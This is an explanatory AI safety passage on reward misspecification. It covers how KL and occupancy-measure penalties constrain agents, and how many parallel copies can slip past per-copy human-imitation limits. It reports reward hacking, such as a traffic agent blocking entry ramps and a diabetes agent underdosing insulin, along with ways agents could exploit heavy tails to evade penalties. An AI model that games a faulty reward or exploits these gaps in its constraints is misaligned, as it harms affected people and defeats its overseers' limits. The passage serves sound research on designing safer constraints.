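A wrong reward can cause trouble even with a perfect model of people. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) divide the reward into the true value of the outcome and an error. They study errors with heavy tails, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the reward people would earn has a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from people. If the error causes the heavy tail and the true value has a light one, these policies do no better than people on true value.

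In an invented example, an agent that imitates people has a 1/t² chance of earning more than t, for any t above 1, so it earns more than 1,000 in one run in a million. Raising that to one run in 100 adds about 20 to its average reward and produces a divergence of 0.08 nats from the original imitator. If the agent instead earns more than a million in one run in 100,000, its average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. If the chance of earning more than t were e^−t, a light tail, adding 20 to the average would take a divergence of at least 17 nats.

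The extreme runs may combine abilities that people almost never show together, but the agent needs these runs so rarely that the penalty is very small.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies can score just as well and that the outcome depends on the training. Their more encouraging result is that weakening the penalty can make the true value grow without limit. This requires that the error and the true value are independent, that both have light tails, and that the true value has no upper limit. They think independence probably fails in practice, but the heavy-tail result doesn't require it.

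They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers. Most samples looked light-tailed, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. An agent that used the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

A reward with a maximum avoids the problem. The reward for winning or losing a game is bounded, and so is the reward of 1 or −1 for the simulated cars. But capping the reward can distort a task in which extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to account for huge losses if its reward were clipped.

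### Limits on the situations an agent reaches

Small differences between an agent's actions and a person's can lead the agent into situations that people rarely reach. Suppose that people rest in 30% of the hours they work, and an agent never does. Each decision to carry on diverges from human behavior by only 0.36 nats. People spend about 1.4% of their working hours at least 12 hours after their last rest, but the agent eventually spends nearly all of its time there.

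The occupancy measure records how often an agent is in each situation and what it does there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)]

The sum runs over time steps t, and the term 1(…) is 1 if the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count less. If s includes the hours since the last rest, the tireless agent's occupancy measure is very different from people's.

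Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulator of diabetes patients. The faulty reward put too much weight on saving money, so the agent gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Its actions stayed close to the reference, but the patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

The occupancy measure is a kind of marginal distribution, because it ignores which steps belong to the same run. For example, a person might have a 60% chance of solving each of the 40 unrelated puzzles in a session. An agent that solves all 40 in 60% of its sessions and none in the rest has the same occupancy measure as the person, but its divergence from the person over a whole session is 26 nats. A limit on occupancy would rule out this agent only if the description of each situation included the results so far.

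Occupancy measures are also harder to estimate than action probabilities. The designer can calculate how much two policies diverge in a given situation directly from their action probabilities, but has no formula for how often each policy reaches that situation. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from those of the reference policy, and used its output to estimate the penalty. The second network has to keep learning as the agent changes, and its mistakes affect the agent's training.

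Their theorem assumes that the designer's reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits. The agent must also never do anything that the reference policy never does. If G is the agent's gain over the reference in the designer's reward, measured in standard deviations, then its gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) · (G − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

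Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, which grows much faster than KL divergence when the agent does things that are rare under the reference policy. With r = 0.8, G = 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9 and the other values stay the same, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward might fall.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties on tasks with faulty rewards. In the traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars and earned reward for high average speed. Without a penalty, it learned to block the motorway's entry ramps so that the cars already on the motorway could go faster. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. The traffic and blood sugar figures are in thousands.

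| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Blood sugar | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Faulty reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
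| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the blood sugar task, penalising actions left the agent no better than the reference policy, while penalising occupancy brought it close to an agent trained on the true reward. The choice between KL and χ² made little difference there, but χ² mattered more in the tomato task. In the pandemic task, the agent still did far worse than one trained on the true reward.

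These results show the penalties at their best, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a real designer couldn't measure. The estimates could also be unstable. In a version based only on situations, not actions, the KL penalty gave a median of −1.34 in the traffic task, with a standard deviation of 22.6 across five training runs.

Kwa and colleagues argue that applying KL divergence to occupancy does not fix its weakness with heavy tails. The χ² divergence works better in the example of rewards above 1,000 and above a million. It is about 100 in both cases, whereas the KL divergence falls towards zero as the agent aims for rarer rewards.

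Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem keeps the true reward from falling, but it doesn't limit ability, because the true reward can still rise far above what any person achieves.

### Dimensions with no human range

Some qualities of an agent don't appear in human records, such as how many copies of it are running, because there is only ever one of each person. A company can run many copies of an agent at once, and a penalty on each copy can't limit their number, because every copy may behave just like a person.

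Suppose that 100 copies each imitate the chess player exactly, and the designer keeps only the best game. Each copy has a divergence of zero. The best of the 100 games typically contains about 31 best moves instead of her average of 24. For n copies, the divergence of the selected game is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.6 nats for 100 copies. This is similar to a quantilizer that picks from the best 1% of games, but the improvement comes entirely from the number of copies.

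The effect is larger on problems where a correct answer is easy to recognise. If an agent matches a person who solves such a problem in 10% of attempts, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 independent copies succeeds. Copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration by Anthropic in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem and shared their findings in a common forum. Over 800 hours of combined work, the agents closed 97% of the target performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

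The comparison depends heavily on which humans serve as the reference. The agents' 800 hours come to about 89 hours each, less than four days if they ran without a break. Two people working 40 hours each would put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. It might be fairer to compare the agents with a team of nine people, or with two people given ten weeks, and each choice would imply a different human level.

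Running more copies of an agent helps with some tasks more than others. OpenAI points out that a failure in any part of the research process can delay the whole process, and that the hardest work to automate becomes the bottleneck. For example, a thousand copies could run experiments in parallel but still have to wait for a person to decide what to try next.

Running an agent many times also makes rare behaviour common. If people do something harmful once in a million runs, a single copy that imitates them and completes 1,000 runs a day would do it about once in three years. A thousand such copies would together do it about once a day. A quantilizer's bound on total expected harm also grows with the number of runs, because the bound applies to each run separately.

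A designer could cap the number of copies at one, since there is only one of each person. To allow more, the designer has to treat the whole group as a single agent and limit its combined results and total divergence. The reference then has to be a team of a stated size working for a stated time, and the designer needs records of what such teams achieve together. Records of individuals working alone don't show how well they would divide the work or how much time they would lose explaining things to each other.
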